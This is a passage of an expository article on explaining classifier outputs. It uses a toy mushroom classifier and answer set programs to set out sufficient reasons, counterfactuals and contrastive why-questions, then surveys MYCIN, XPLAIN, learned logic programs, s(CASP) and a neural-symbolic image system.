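# Answering "why" questions about a classifier's output with controlled vocabularies and templates

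## How a why-question becomes a query

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. People who receive such a label often want to know why, and since the 1970s programmers have built systems that reply in ordinary sentences. In some of these systems, the designers fix the patterns a question may follow and a controlled vocabulary, which is a list of words that questions and answers may use, each with one agreed meaning. A program turns the question into a query to a store of statements or to the classifier itself, then puts the result into a sentence template.

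The restriction gives every accepted question an exact meaning. It also excludes many questions people would like to ask, and it doesn't establish whether the final answer is true of the classifier or only of something the designers built around it.

### One question from start to finish

Take a small mushroom classifier, invented for illustration and no guide to real mushrooms. Someone records three relations for each specimen: white_gills(X), foul(X) for a foul smell, and ring(X) for a ring on the stem. A relation is a property or link that holds or fails to hold of particular objects. A literal is a single statement that a relation holds or does not hold, such as foul(m1) or ¬foul(m1). The classifier has two rules:

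```
r1:  poisonous(X) ← white_gills(X), not edible(X)
r2:  edible(X)    ← ring(X), ¬foul(X)
```

The head of a rule, on the left, holds if the literals in its body, on the right, hold. The negation ¬foul(X) requires an explicit record that the smell is absent, whereas the negation "not edible(X)" requires only that the program cannot conclude edible(X). If neither rule yields a label, the classifier assigns the label "unknown".

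Specimen m1 has white gills, a foul smell and a ring. The smell blocks r2, so nothing stands in the way of r1, and the program arrives at this answer set, a consistent set of literals that a logic program licenses:

```
{ white_gills(m1), foul(m1), ring(m1), poisonous(m1) }
```

Lierler's *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024) describes the test for an answer set that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced in 1988. One guesses a set, deletes every rule whose body contains "not C" for some C in the guess, and removes the "not" conditions that remain. The guess is an answer set if it is a smallest set that satisfies the remaining rules. The set above does not contain edible(m1), so r1 becomes "poisonous(m1) if white_gills(m1)", and the observations plus this shorter rule produce exactly the guessed set. A guess that included edible(m1) would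 fail, because no remaining rule could produce it.

A person types "How come m1 is toxic?" The parser, which turns the words of a question into a query or an operation, replaces "how come" with "why" and "toxic" with "poisonous", because the vocabulary includes the replacements but not the original words. The result, "Why is m1 poisonous?", matches the question template "Why is [object] [label]?". A question template is a fixed pattern with slots that the designers have tied to one kind of query. In this case, the query retrieves the rule that produced the label and the contents of that rule's body.

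To answer it the system keeps two further relations. One, fired(object, rule, label), records which rule gave which label to which specimen. The other, body(rule, item, kind), lists the conditions of each rule. A request for everything that satisfies a stated pattern of relations is a relational query, and in logic this one reads:

```
{ (R, I, K) : fired(m1, R, poisonous) ∧ body(R, I, K) }
```

In SQL, the standard language of relational databases, the same request is:

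```sql
SELECT f.rule, b.item, b.kind
FROM fired AS f JOIN body AS b ON b.rule = f.rule
WHERE f.object = 'm1' AND f.label = 'poisonous';
```

Either form returns two rows for r1, "white_gills, holds" and "edible, not derived". An answer template, a ready-made sentence with slots for the result, turns them into "m1 is poisonous because it has white gills and no rule shows that it is edible." Researchers have used much the same steps to answer questions about images with answer set programs, and to answer questions from stored explanations with SQL.

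### A rule, a sufficient set or a change

Something is odd about that answer. It leaves out the foul smell, although without the smell the classifier would have labelled m1 edible. The smell did its work by blocking r2, and a query for the rule that fired does not look there. With only three features it is possible to write out everything the classifier does:

| White gills | Foul smell | Ring | Label |
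|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | poisonous (m1) |
| yes | yes | no | poisonous (m2) |
| yes | no | no | poisonous |
| yes | no | yes | edible |
| no | no | yes | edible |
| no | yes | yes | unknown |
| no | yes | no | unknown |
| no | no | no | unknown |

A person who asks "why" may want a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the label whatever the other features are. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use the name sufficient reason; others write "abductive explanation". The definition in symbols follows Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. Let F be the set of all possible inputs, κ the function from inputs to labels, v the input in question and c = κ(v) its label. A set of features α is a sufficient reason for c if

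```
for all x in F:  (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in α)  →  κ(x) = c
```

and no proper subset of α passes the same test. For m1 the only sufficient reason is white gills together with a foul smell. Both rows of the table with those two values read "poisonous", and neither value is enough alone.

The person may instead want the smallest change that would alter the label, a counterfactual. Write d(v, x) for the number of features on which v and x differ (the Hamming distance). The closest counterfactuals to v are the inputs in

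```
E(v) = { x in F : κ(x) ≠ c  and  d(v, x) = d* }
where d* is the least d(v, y) over all y in F with κ(y) ≠ c
```

Either of two single changes would give specimen m1 a different label. Removing the smell changes the label to "edible", and removing the white gills changes it to "unknown".

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that sufficient reasons can be derived from minimal changes, which are the minimal sets of features whose alteration can change the label. Every sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the minimal changes, meaning a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each of them. The same is true with the two kinds of explanation swapped. For m1, the minimal changes are {gills} and {smell}, so the only sufficient reason is {gills, smell}. An algorithm that lists all the explanations of one kind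 can therefore produce the other.

For specimen m2, which lacks a ring, white gills with a foul smell are sufficient for "poisonous", and so are white gills with no ring. Darwiche and Hirth point out that a decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons, so when an answer template prints only one of them after "because", the reader doesn't see the others.

The rule that produced a label can also include conditions that weren't necessary for it. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) use a textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips an item. For a short follow-up by a known author, the tree checks length, then thread, then author, and predicts "reads". But short length and a known author are enough, because the tree also predicts "reads" for every short item on a new thread. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) uses cases like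 this to argue against the practice of explaining a prediction by the path the input followed.

The three requests also differ in what it takes to run them. The query for the fired rule joins two stored tables. A sufficient reason makes a claim about every possible input, including ones that nobody has seen, so the query has to go to the classifier. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, do this for classifiers with two labels, positive and negative. They write each notion of explanation as a fixed formula. The one for a sufficient set, before any demand that it be minimal, is:

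```
wAXp(x, y) := Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (Pos(x) → AllPos(y))
                              ∧ (¬Pos(x) → AllNeg(y))
```

Here x is a complete description of an input and y is a partial description that agrees with it. AllPos(y) holds when every way of filling in the gaps in y gets the positive label, and AllNeg(y) is the same for the negative label. An earlier language, FOIL, could express this and also require that no smaller part of y guarantee the same label. Arenas and colleagues proved that FOIL cannot pick out the sufficient reason with the fewest features, even for decision trees, and they added a relation that compares partial descriptions by how many features they fill in. Any fixed ExplAIner query then takes a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. This guarantee depends on being able to check AllPos and AllNeg quickly,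 which is possible for decision trees but may not be for many other classifiers.

### Poisonous rather than what?

A why-question can also leave its alternatives unstated. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which can mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question but not the first. Van Fraassen concludes that a why-question has the form "Why P in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives that the context usually supplies. His full account represents a question by its topic P, its contrast-class X, and a relevance relation R that determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. For a warped electrical conductor, a reason could be an event that led up to the warping, a standing condition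 such as a magnetic field, or the function that the warping serves.

A question template has to settle the topic, the contrast and the relevance relation R. "Why is [object] [label]?" has a slot for the topic but none for the contrast. The designers settle R when they choose whether the query looks for a fired rule, a sufficient set or a change, and the person asking can't tell from the wording which they chose. Van Fraassen also lists what a why-question presupposes: that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that some relevant reason is true. The first presupposition is false for "Why is m1 edible?" because the classifier labelled m1 poisonous. The SQL query would return no rows, and a system that passed the empty result to its answer template would print an unfinished sentence, something like "m1 is edible because". A better reply would correct the question by giving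 the actual label.

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton observes that a cause can explain why an effect occurred rather than one alternative, but not rather than another. A drought may explain why India had a famine in one year rather than in other years. It does not explain why the famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought, but India's lack of food reserves might. On Lipton's "difference model", a contrastive explanation often cites a cause of the effect that has no counterpart in the contrasting case.

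The mushroom table illustrates this. The right answer to "Why is m1 poisonous rather than edible?" is "because it has a foul smell". White gills don't explain the difference, since a mushroom with white gills, a ring and no smell gets the label "edible". The right answer to "Why is m1 poisonous rather than unknown?" is "because it has white gills". Here the smell doesn't explain the difference, since a foul-smelling mushroom without white gills gets the label "unknown".

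For Lipton the ideal comparison would set a thing beside itself in a nearby possible world where the effect did not occur. Nobody can observe that, so people compare one patient with another, or one country with another. With a classifier the ideal comparison is cheap: change one value of m1 and run it again. (Whether any real mushroom has the altered combination of values is a further matter, and the definitions above ignore it.)

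Those definitions have a weakness here because the condition κ(x) ≠ c treats every other label as the contrast. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates the general problem with Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains well why he drank water rather than nothing, but poorly why he drank water rather than tea, and "not drinking water" covers both alternatives. Similarly, the single closest counterfactual for specimen m2 removes the white gills and leads to "unknown", which does not help someone who asked why m2 is not edible. The query should instead use κ(x) = c′, where c′ is the label the person has in mind. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) calls this adaptation possible and simple for contrastive explanations. With c′ set to "edible", the answer is that m2 would need to have no smell and to have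 a ring.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two easily confused terms. The foil is the alternative outcome, and the counterfactual is the hypothetical case in which the cause did not occur. For a classifier, the foil is another label and the counterfactual is an altered input.

Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, disputes that the contrast is part of the question, arguing that the contrastive reading and the plain "Why P?" can and should be equivalent. Lipton replies to a version of this view on which one first explains the effect and then observes that it excluded the alternative. If that were right, whatever explained an effect against one incompatible alternative would explain it against all of them, and white gills would explain "poisonous rather than edible", which they do not. Temple's position does fit one of the three kinds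 of answer, the sufficient reason, because it rules out every other label at once. For m1, "white gills and a foul smell" therefore answers both contrasts, though it gives each person a feature they did not need. The contrast matters most when the answer is partial, as one-sentence answers usually are.

### What the system "believes"

Descriptions of several systems that answer why-questions use the word "belief", in three quite different senses. The safest general definition of a belief is a literal that the system treats as true, as long as the component that treats it as true is also named.

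In a logic program, the beliefs are the literals in an answer set. Lierler quotes Gelfond and Lifschitz, who described answer sets as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold" given the program as premises. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008) adds the principle that the reasoner believes only what it is forced to believe. This is one interpretation of the mathematics. Lierler describes another school that uses the same programs to solve search problems and treats an answer set as a solution rather than as an agent's beliefs.

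The belief reading affects wording. *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog* treats a literal as true if it is in the answer set, false if its contrary is in the set, and unknown otherwise. The answer set for m1 contains neither edible(m1) nor ¬edible(m1), so edible(m1) is strictly unknown, even though the program labels m1 poisonous.

An entry in a table of explanations, such as the row "m1, r1, poisonous" in the `fired` relation, is a record that some program wrote. The program may have written it at the moment of classification, or a month later using a different method. A query will return the row even if it is out of date or wrong about the classifier.

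The third use concerns neural networks. As a network processes an input, its units take on numerical values called activations. Suppose a network had labelled m1 from a photograph. An observer might be able to predict from the activations whether the mushroom has a ring, and might report that the network "believes" there is one. The activations would then contain information about the ring, but the network may not use it, just as the presence of a ring made no difference to the label of m1 under r1 and r2. The network also has no list of literals for a query to search, so someone has to build another component to turn activations into statements, and that component can introduce errors.

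### Two kinds of faithfulness

An answer can go wrong before the query runs or when the result is put into words. The wording is faithful to the query result if it includes everything the query returned and adds nothing. "m1 is poisonous because it has white gills" leaves out a row. "m1 is poisonous because it has white gills and is not edible" adds a claim, because the query returned "not derived", which means only that m1 was not proved edible. A fixed template makes such errors easy to find and fix, because a programmer can check the wording once for each kind of row.

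An explanation is faithful to the classifier if it names what produced the label. Suppose a neural network labels the mushrooms, and someone later fitted r1 and r2 to imitate it. Their labels might match the network's on every specimen in the collection even if the network relies on cap colour and they do not. Each answer would then match its query result but give the wrong reason for the network's label. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) call explanation methods that treat the classifier as a black box "heuristic" because these methods give no formal guarantee about the underlying model.

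A sufficient reason computed from the classifier itself avoids that error, but it also doesn't identify what produced the label. If we replace r1 with two rules, one that gives "poisonous" for white gills and a foul smell and one that gives it for white gills and no ring, all eight labels in the table stay the same, as does every sufficient reason and every counterfactual. But a different rule now fires for m1, and its body mentions the smell. This change doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the classifier would do with other mushrooms, but explaining how it reached this label requires a record of the rule that fired, produced by the program that did the labelling.

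## Rule-based classifiers from MYCIN to learned logic programs

Recording which rule fired is easiest when the rules themselves produce the label. Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a well-known early example, in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. A doctor answers prompts about a patient, and the program infers which organisms are likely to be responsible and which drugs to give. Identifying an organism is a kind of classification, though MYCIN often returns several labels, each with a certainty factor that expresses how strongly the evidence supports it. In one consultation, the candidates for an organism were E. coli (.74), bacteroides (.7) and six others with lower certainty factors.

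The explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that the same rule in English would partly explain to a doctor why the program needed an answer. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added another command, HOW, as part of a program named TEIRESIAS.

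### Up and down a chain of goals

Every MYCIN rule consists of parts from a library of 60, and each part has an English template with blanks. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give a rule for recognising Neisseria bacteria. Two of its parts, with the English for each, are:

```
(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)
    the morphology of the organism is coccus

(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
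    strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity
    of the organism is Neisseria
```

CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is working on. Because the program builds the English from the rule's parts, a programmer can add a rule without writing any text for it, and the printed rule always matches the one that runs.

MYCIN reasons backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tries the rules that draw conclusions about identity. A condition it cannot yet check becomes a subgoal, which it pursues through further rules or a question to the doctor. It builds a history tree that records every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and the clause at which any rule failed.

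Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The chain of goals above that question looks like this:

```
identity of ORGANISM-1
    ↑ RULE003 uses the category
category of ORGANISM-1
    ↑ RULE037 uses the place of infection
caught in hospital?        (question 15)
```

When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN first restates the question, since "why" could mean several things. Here it takes the doctor to be asking why it is important to determine whether the infection was acquired in the hospital. It then gives the goal one level up, which is to determine the organism's category, and shows RULE037, separating the conditions already met from the one still unknown. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, a rod, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection was also not acquired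 in the hospital, there is strong evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up another level, to RULE003 and the organism's identity.

The HOW command moves down MYCIN's chain of reasoning. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the point about oxygen, it cites RULE027. When the doctor asks about the gram stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered. MYCIN always traces a belief back to either a rule or something the user typed.

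As Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out, WHY has only one meaning inside the program. It requests the rule in which the current goal appears and the goal that this rule would settle. In the notation used for the mushroom query, with G as the current goal, that is roughly:

```
{ (R, H) : active(R) ∧ condition(R, G) ∧ concludes_about(R, H) }
```

MYCIN's WHY command explains why the program needs a piece of information. To find out why an organism got its label, a doctor has to use HOW or type a full question.

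Davis's account of TEIRESIAS, *Explanation* (1980), states the assumption behind both commands, that replaying a program's actions can explain them if the level of detail is right. A chess program explains almost nothing if it reports that it "picked the best choice", and gives too much detail if it lists its register operations. Davis treated the use of a single rule as the smallest event worth reporting. Where accuracy and clarity conflicted, Davis chose accuracy, despite a temptation to "dress things up just a bit". For example, the first eight or nine questions of a consultation come from a start-up routine with its own odd mechanisms, and a doctor who asked about them could get a truthful but baffling reply. Davis also thought the method would fail for a diagnostic program that calculates probabilities with Bayes' theorem, because no level of detail would make its steps resemble a doctor's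 reasoning.

### Typed questions

At the end of a consultation, a doctor can type questions in ordinary English. The question answerer has a dictionary of about 1,400 words from the field of infectious disease, which links each word to a preferred synonym. For example, a doctor might ask, "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" (A contaminant is an organism that got into the sample by accident.) The program replaces "decide" with "conclude" and compares the result with about 50 patterns. The matching pattern identifies the question as a request for rules and separates the words about a rule's conditions from the words about its conclusion.

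The remaining words supply weighted clues about which of MYCIN's parameters the doctor means. CONTAMINANT gets a weight of 4, and an irrelevant parameter such as SAMEBUG gets 1. The program keeps only the strongest clues, which leaves a query for every rule that concludes anything about contamination, whatever the rule's conditions. It lists the numbers of the ten matching rules and offers to print the rules themselves.

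To ask about a particular consultation, the doctor has to name the organism or culture, and the program fills an answer template from the history tree. The reply to "How do you know that ORGANISM-1 is E. coli?" shows the doctor's estimate of .3, then three rules that raised the total to .47, .55 and .74. This reply lists everything that contributed to the label, whereas the mushroom answer cited a single rule.

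MYCIN answers "Why did you rule out streptococcus?" in two steps. It retrieves every rule that could have concluded streptococcus, here only RULE033, and then looks up why that rule failed. The rule requires a round organism, and this one is a rod. MYCIN can also handle a question with a false presupposition. If a doctor asks why it didn't conclude that the organism is E. coli when it did, MYCIN explains how it reached that conclusion.

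MYCIN's answers were still often unsatisfactory. According to the project's history, a seminar in 1979 and 1980 examined bad answers to find the causes. The program had no memory of the conversation, so each question had to be complete in itself. It also misinterpreted questions, and the group found that some simple ones could mean four or five different things. Many other problems came from gaps in the rules.

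### Reciting a rule and justifying it

One MYCIN rule prohibits prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The program can print this rule but cannot give the reason for it. Clancey explains that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can recognise when to break the rule, such as when an infection is dangerous enough to matter more than discoloured teeth.

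Clancey ran into the problem while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and found that the rules omitted more than their justifications. RULE535 names two likely causes of bacterial meningitis if, among other things, the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The age condition is there for screening, based on an assumption that children aren't alcoholics, and is not evidence about bacteria. A template that prints the whole rule after "because" makes both conditions look like evidence. Some of MYCIN's behaviour also had no medical reason. It tries rules in the order people entered them, so the true answer to "Why did you ask about that first?" is often that someone entered that rule first.

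William Swartout found a similar gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that adjusts the dose of a heart drug. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say aloud any questions that occurred to them. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout, answering for the program, replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could not give that answer, because the programmer had used the medical reasons when writing the code but the code could run without them. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout compares the program to a cook who bakes a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

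Swartout's remedy was to have a second program write the first one and keep its notes. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes a system that starts from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains facts, such as that low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to take over the job of setting its pace, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles contain methods in general form. One of them concerns any finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug also causes:

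```
Goal:       anticipate drug toxicity
Rationale:  Finding        → Dangerous deviation
            Increased drug → Dangerous deviation
Method:     if Finding exists, reduce the dose;
            otherwise maintain it
```

XPLAIN searches the domain model for facts that fit the rationale. It finds two, high calcium and low potassium, and writes a piece of dosing code for each. It also stores the principle and the facts that led to the code. When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", it gives the goal, then the matching facts, then the method with the blanks filled in. The reply explains that low potassium and digitalis both make the same dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. When asked the same question about calcium, the old program could only list its goals, which were to begin therapy,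 to check sensitivities, and to check the sensitivity due to calcium.

Unusually, this justification is both a medical argument for the rule and a true account of where the rule came from, because the facts in it were used to produce the code. But the chain of reasons has to end somewhere, and in XPLAIN it ends at the domain model, whose causal links are not justified further. The method also requires a lot of work from the designers, who have to write down the facts and principles before they have a working program.

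Clancey tried using a small program to explain existing rules. It related the conditions of each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that their resistance to infection is low. A larger project, NEOMYCIN, rebuilt the rule base to separate the plan for reaching a diagnosis from the medical facts. This took many hours of interviews with the people who had written the original rules.

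However, a good medical reason for a rule may have played no part in producing the label. Clancey reports that doctors who follow such rules often can't say why they are correct, or give a reason only slowly and tentatively. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but the rule still works. The story about alcoholics may well be a sound explanation of the medicine, but MYCIN did not use it to classify anything, so the printed rule is what explains the program's output.

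As a student on the MYCIN project, Clancey labelled a printout of its rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

### Rules that nobody wrote

When a program learns its rules from examples, there are no rule authors to interview. Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a process*, use inductive logic programming, a method that searches for rules which, together with background facts, cover the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If T is the background and M the set of learned rules, the search has to achieve:

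```
T ∪ M ⊨ p    for every positive example p
T ∪ M ⊭ n    for every negative example n
```

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". The program finds a rule that covers at least one positive example and no negative examples, preferring rules that score well on a measure such as the number of positive examples covered. It adds the rule to M and repeats until the rules in M cover every positive example.

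The task is a toy one: would one living being track down another? The background is a network of facts about plants and animals, including that Bobby is a rabbit. There are eight positive examples, among them Bobby and a dandelion, and eight negative ones, such as the dandelion and Bobby in the other order. From these the program learned two rules:

```
tracks_down(X,Y) ← is(X, carnivore), is(Y, herbivore)
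tracks_down(X,Y) ← is(X, herbivore), is(Y, plant)
```

To classify a pair, the program looks for a proof. Finzel and colleagues save each successful step as a tree and put the word "because" between a node and the nodes directly below it. (Other researchers have built similar trees over the beliefs of a robot.) For Bobby and the dandelion the tree reads:

```
Bobby tracks down dandelion
  because  Bobby is a herbivore
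             because  Bobby is a rabbit
             and      a rabbit is a herbivore
  and      dandelion is a plant
```

The user first sees only the top level of this explanation: "Bobby tracks down dandelion, because Bobby is a herbivore and dandelion is a plant". The user can then ask why Bobby is a herbivore, and keep asking why until the answer is a stored fact, at which point the user can ask for a picture. The user can also ask a general question, "What does tracks_down mean?", which the system answers from the rules.

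The word "because" is a poor choice for that general question. The template turns the first rule into the statement that X tracks down Y because X is a carnivore and Y is a herbivore. The rule doesn't establish that any particular X is a carnivore, so "if" would have been accurate.

The individual answers are exact, since the sentence and the label come from the same proof, but they may not be sensible. If someone added a house cat and a cow to the network, the first rule would conclude that the cat tracks down the cow, and the explanation would be just as fluent as the one about Bobby. The learned rules also ignore carnivorous plants and cannibals, as Finzel and colleagues mention. A user who asks why the first rule is right can only be told that it fits sixteen examples and scored better than the alternatives the program considered. That would be the equivalent of XPLAIN's notes for a learned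 rule, but the explanatory tree doesn't include it. Finzel and colleagues were still preparing their user study when they published, so they couldn't yet report whether the trees help people.

### A proof for "why not"

Finzel and colleagues build trees only for positive classifications. When the system finds no proof that the dandelion tracks down Bobby, it concludes that the dandelion does not, so it has no tree to explore. MYCIN handled questions about negative classifications with a special routine that looked up failed rules. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general solution, the s(CASP) interpreter, which constructs rules for negated statements and proves them like any others.

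The construction starts from the assumption that the rules for a statement are the only ways it can be true. The mushroom classifier has one rule for "edible", which requires a ring and an explicit record that there is no foul smell. Under that assumption a mushroom fails to be edible exactly when one of the two conditions fails:

```
edible(X)      ↔  ring(X) ∧ ¬foul(X)
not edible(X)  ↔  not ring(X) ∨ not ¬foul(X)
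```

s(CASP) turns the second line into two new rules, which Arias and colleagues refer to as dual rules:

```
not edible(X) ← not ring(X)
not edible(X) ← ring(X), not ¬foul(X)
```

The second rule repeats ring(X) so that the two cases never overlap, which reduces searching and prevents redundant justifications. If a statement has several rules, its dual requires all of them to fail.

The justification for specimen m1 can now go further than the query in the previous section, which stopped at "no rule shows that it is edible":

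```
poisonous(m1)
  because  white_gills(m1)
  and      not edible(m1)
             because  ring(m1)
             and      not ¬foul(m1)
```

This justification includes the smell, but only indirectly. Its last line means that nothing shows the smell to be absent, so a mushroom that nobody had sniffed would get the same justification. An answer template that turned this line into "because it has a foul smell" would overstate what was proved. With s(CASP), the programmer can attach a sentence pattern to each predicate or rely on a generic translation, and is therefore responsible for getting such wording right.

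Arias and colleagues work through a program that recommends treatments for poor eyesight. Peter is short-sighted, likes sports, is afraid to touch his eyes, and is a student without rich parents. The program recommends an implanted lens, and its justification shows that it rejected laser surgery because Peter is short of money. It also had a second ground for rejecting surgery, but s(CASP) stops once it has one proof for each statement it needs. This keeps answers short, and Arias and colleagues argue that justifying every negated statement can make the number of justifications grow exponentially with the size of the program. However, Peter can't tell from the answer whether more money would have changed the advice.

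Some of the proofs are also uninformative. In another example, Bob goes to the opera on any day he isn't at home, and stays at home on any day he isn't at the opera. He is definitely at home on Monday. For every other day, s(CASP) justifies his being at the opera by the fact that he is not at home, and his not being at home by the fact that he is at the opera. This circular reasoning is legitimate, because the program allows both possibilities for a Tuesday, each in its own answer set, but it doesn't explain why Bob is at the opera rather than at home. Rules used as a classifier, with one label for each input, need to avoid such loops.

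The same construction works on learned rules. Finzel and colleagues did not use s(CASP), but it is easy to apply dual rules to their classifier by hand. One of the negative examples is Fluffy, a herbivore, and the dog Argo. For Fluffy not to track down Argo, both learned rules have to fail:

```
not tracks_down(fluffy, argo)
  because  not is(fluffy, carnivore)     (first rule fails)
  and      is(fluffy, herbivore),
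           not is(argo, plant)           (second rule fails)
```

The explanation is that Fluffy does not track down Argo because Fluffy is not a carnivore and Argo is not a plant. Here "not" means that the statement cannot be proved from the background network. If a fact about Fluffy is missing from the network, the explanation could be false about the animal but still correctly account for the label. FOLD-R++, an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions from tables of data, passes its rules to s(CASP), which produces both the prediction and the justification in the same run.

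The guarantee in all these systems covers only what happens after the rules receive their facts. MYCIN accepted the gram stain result the doctor reported. Finzel and colleagues suggest that neural networks could one day act as sensors for a system like theirs, supplying facts from images. If such a network misclassified Argo as a rabbit, the rules would conclude that Argo tracks down dandelions. The user could follow the proof through every "because" to the statement that Argo is a rabbit without learning why the network made that classification.

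## Questioning an image classifier about block towers and traffic signs

*Integrating Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Inductive Learning With Deep Learning* (Riley and Sridharan, 2019) described a system that uses neural networks as sensors, two years before Finzel and colleagues suggested doing so. Convolutional neural networks, a type suited to images, supply facts about a picture, and an answer set program uses those facts to classify it. Riley and Sridharan tried the system on two collections of images. The first has 2,500 images from a physics simulator, showing towers of up to five blocks, which the system must label stable or unstable. The second has about 7,000 photographs of Belgian traffic signs of 62 types. A user can ask "What is making this structure unstable?" about a tower, or "What is the sign's message?" about a sign.

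The rules don't cover every picture, so there are two routes to an answer:

```
picture → feature networks → literals → rules

  if the rules give a label:    the program also answers the question
  if the rules give no label:   a decision tree gives the label, and
                                a recurrent network answers the question
```

The program can look up its own rules when it answers. The recurrent network has no access to the reasons for the label.

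### From a picture to literals

Each feature has its own network. A tower has four features: the number of blocks, whether the tower leans, whether its base is narrow or wide, and whether any block is displaced, meaning badly balanced on the one below. A traffic sign has seven: the main symbol (39 possibilities), a secondary symbol, the shape, the main colour, the border colour, the background image, and whether a cross runs through the sign. Riley and Sridharan picked the features themselves. They started each network small and added layers until its accuracy levelled off or passed a threshold such as 90%.

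The program receives the networks' outputs as literals. For an invented tower s1, with three blocks and the top one hanging too far over the edge, they would be:

```
num_blocks(s1, 3)          base(s1, wide)
¬struc_type(s1, lean)      block_displaced(s1)
```

Two of the published rules for towers, with the relation names made uniform, are:

```
¬stable(S) ← block_displaced(S)
stable(S)  ← num_blocks(S, 2), ¬struc_type(S, lean)
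```

So any tower with a displaced block is unstable, and any pair of blocks that doesn't lean is stable. The program concludes ¬stable(s1).

The preprint, Riley and Sridharan's *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning Guiding Deep Learning for Explainable Visual Question Answering* (2019), lacks the negation sign in the rule about pairs. As printed, a pair of blocks is stable if it leans, but the sentence explaining the rule means the opposite. The journal article and a workshop version, Riley and Sridharan's *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning to Guide Deep Learning for Explainable Visual Question Answering* (2019), both include the negation, so the preprint almost certainly contains a misprint. The same error in the program would change the labels, and users given an accurate report of the rule would read that the tower was stable because it leaned.

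The rules and the networks must also use the same vocabulary. Riley and Sridharan's rule for a stop sign requires a red sign with the symbol "stoptext" and the shape "octagon". But their list of the network's possible shapes includes a hexagon and no octagon, and their examples of symbols include "stop" rather than "stoptext". The mismatch may exist only in the article. If the program had it too, no picture could satisfy the rule, and every stop sign would go to the decision tree.

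Riley and Sridharan describe the rules as commonsense knowledge. That description fits the rule about displaced blocks, but Riley's master's thesis, *The advantages of non-monotonic logic in modular architectures* (2019), gives a more statistical method for writing rules. The designer chooses a target accuracy, then tries rules with one condition, such as "if the main colour is blue, the sign is a parking sign", on the training pictures. Rules that reach the target go into the program, and the designer adds another condition to those that fall short. The true answer to why such a rule is in the program would therefore be that it was right about enough of the training pictures.

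### Stable, unstable or neither

The program needs both kinds of negation from the mushroom rules to recognise when it has no label to give. If it doesn't believe stable(s1), it may not believe ¬stable(s1) either:

| The answer set contains | not stable(s1) | not ¬stable(s1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable(s1) | fails | holds | label "stable" |
| ¬stable(s1) | holds | fails | label "unstable" |
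| neither | holds | holds | the decision tree decides |

If someone pushed the top block of s1 back into place, neither of the two printed rules would apply, and Riley and Sridharan's program would pass the tower to the tree. A program that treated "not stable" as "unstable" would instead label the tower unstable, only because nobody had written a rule for upright towers of three blocks.

The two negations can also work together to express a default. Riley and Sridharan adapted the system for a simulated robot that delivers messages in an office, and one of its rules is:

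```
loc(P, L)  if  work_place(P, L), not ¬loc(P, L)
```

The robot assumes that a person is at their usual workplace unless it believes that they are not. If the rule had ¬¬loc(P, L) in place of "not ¬loc(P, L)", the robot would have to know where the person was before it could make this assumption.

Riley and Sridharan interpret an answer set as the program's beliefs, which here include both ¬stable(s1) and block_displaced(s1). The program derived ¬stable(s1) with a rule but took block_displaced(s1) from a neural network without checking it.

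### From the question to the answer sentence

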